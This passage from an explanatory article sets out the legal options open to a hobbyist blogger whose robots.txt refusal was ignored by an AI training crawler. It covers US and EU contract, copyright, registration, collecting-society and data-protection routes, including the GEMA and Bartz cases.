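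Other courts have let contract claims proceed. In the leading case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that came with a database on CD-ROM. It reasoned that copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only those who accept it. That distinction suits someone who bought a box and clicked through a licence better than it suits Atkinson's theory, under which terms on a public page would bind every company whose bot collected them. The more widely such terms apply without clear consent, the more they resemble a private copyright law, and the stronger the case that copyright law should displace them.

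Terms of service have more force against people who open an account. In 2022 a court found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which it had accepted, by scraping the site. But in 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. A Mastodon server's terms likewise have less force against scrapers that collect its public pages without an account.

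A clause limiting load may also be less likely than one limiting copying to be preempted by copyright law, which doesn't regulate how many requests a visitor makes per second. Owners of overloaded servers can also consider suing for trespass to their equipment, but they first have to find out who sent the requests. California's courts also require proof that the defendant impaired the system, which kernel.org could probably provide.

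### A hobbyist whose refusal was ignored

Suppose the radio author's robots.txt disallows all training crawlers, but her log records one fetching her post in March. She first has to show that the visit came from the company that runs the crawler. If the visitor was an undeclared scraper using a home internet connection, she has nobody to sue.

She also needs proof of what her robots.txt contained that day. Under the Hamburg ruling, a company that relies on the mining exception has to prove that there was no valid reservation, but the author must first describe hers. A dated backup would help, as would a copy in the Internet Archive, which is a reason for her not to block the Archive's crawler.

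In the EU, the log might be enough to show that the company copied the post after she had reserved her rights. Proving that it trained on the post is much harder. The company knows whether it did, but she would probably need a court order to find out. The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but under the official template, large developers have to name only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, and a small blog is unlikely to be among them. Planted details like those Seiden and colleagues used can show that a chatbot retrieved a page, but not that a model was trained on it.

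If she lives in the United States and published there, she must register the post with the US Copyright Office before she can sue. What she can claim depends on when she did so:

| When she registered | What she can ask a court for |
|---|---|
| before the copying, or within three months of publishing the post | usually $750 to $30,000 for the work without proving a loss, and possibly her lawyers' fees |
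| later | her actual loss and any profits the company made from the copying |
| never | nothing |

Her actual loss would be one cent, the price per page assumed earlier for pay per crawl, so the amount she could recover depends almost entirely on whether she registered early. In 2025, registration cost $45 for one work by one author, and a blogger could register up to 50 short posts from a three-month period together for $65. Covering a year of posts would have cost her $260, which is more than many hobbyists spend on their sites.

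Even a registered copyright is expensive to enforce in court. In 2013 the Copyright Office cited a survey of lawyers that put the median cost of a copyright case with less than $1 million at stake at $350,000. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, charges $100 and can award up to $30,000, but the company can opt out, and fair use is a defence there too.

A copyright owner in Europe wouldn't have to register her work before suing, but in Germany the loser usually pays both sides' legal costs. Kneschke has taken a case over a single photograph to three levels of court, and the first two ruled against him.

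### Who could act for her

Collecting societies, which manage rights for many authors, are better placed to sue. GEMA, the German society for music, changed its contracts in May 2022 so that it could reserve mining rights for its members, according to a Munich judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). It then sued OpenAI over song lyrics and largely won in November 2025. The court held that the mining exception doesn't cover lyrics that a model has memorised, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains.

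Even after a victory like that, a lone author would face expenses. The court ordered OpenAI to pay 80% of the costs and GEMA to pay the rest, and GEMA would have to put up €200,000 as security for each of two main orders to enforce them before the judgment became final, according to Gesetze Bayern. Songwriters have since gone further. In Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026), the plaintiff held exclusive rights to license its members' music for AI training and AI output, and had declared a reservation on its own website. No such society represents hobbyist websites as a whole, although the RSL Collective wants to.

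American authors can join a class action, where lawyers take a share of any payout instead of charging upfront. After the ruling on pirated books in *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covered only books whose copyrights were registered within certain time limits, so an unregistered blog would get nothing from a settlement on similar terms.

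In the EU, data protection law could give a refusal legal force without relying on copyright. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published in July 2026, name personal blogs among the places where scrapers find personal data. The draft suggests that developers could avoid collecting more personal data than necessary by excluding sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. According to the EDPB, the consultation on the draft closed on 30 October. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons interprets the draft as meaning that scrapers "cannot simply point to public accessibility" when a site has objected.

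The radio author can complain to her national data protection authority for free and without a lawyer. The complaint would cover her name, her photograph and what she writes about her life, but not her instructions for replacing a capacitor. She can write to the company about the instructions, since signatories of the EU's code promise a contact point for complaints from rightsholders. Signatories may decline to act on a complaint if it is clearly unfounded or repeats an earlier one, so she should attach the log entry and her robots.txt file.
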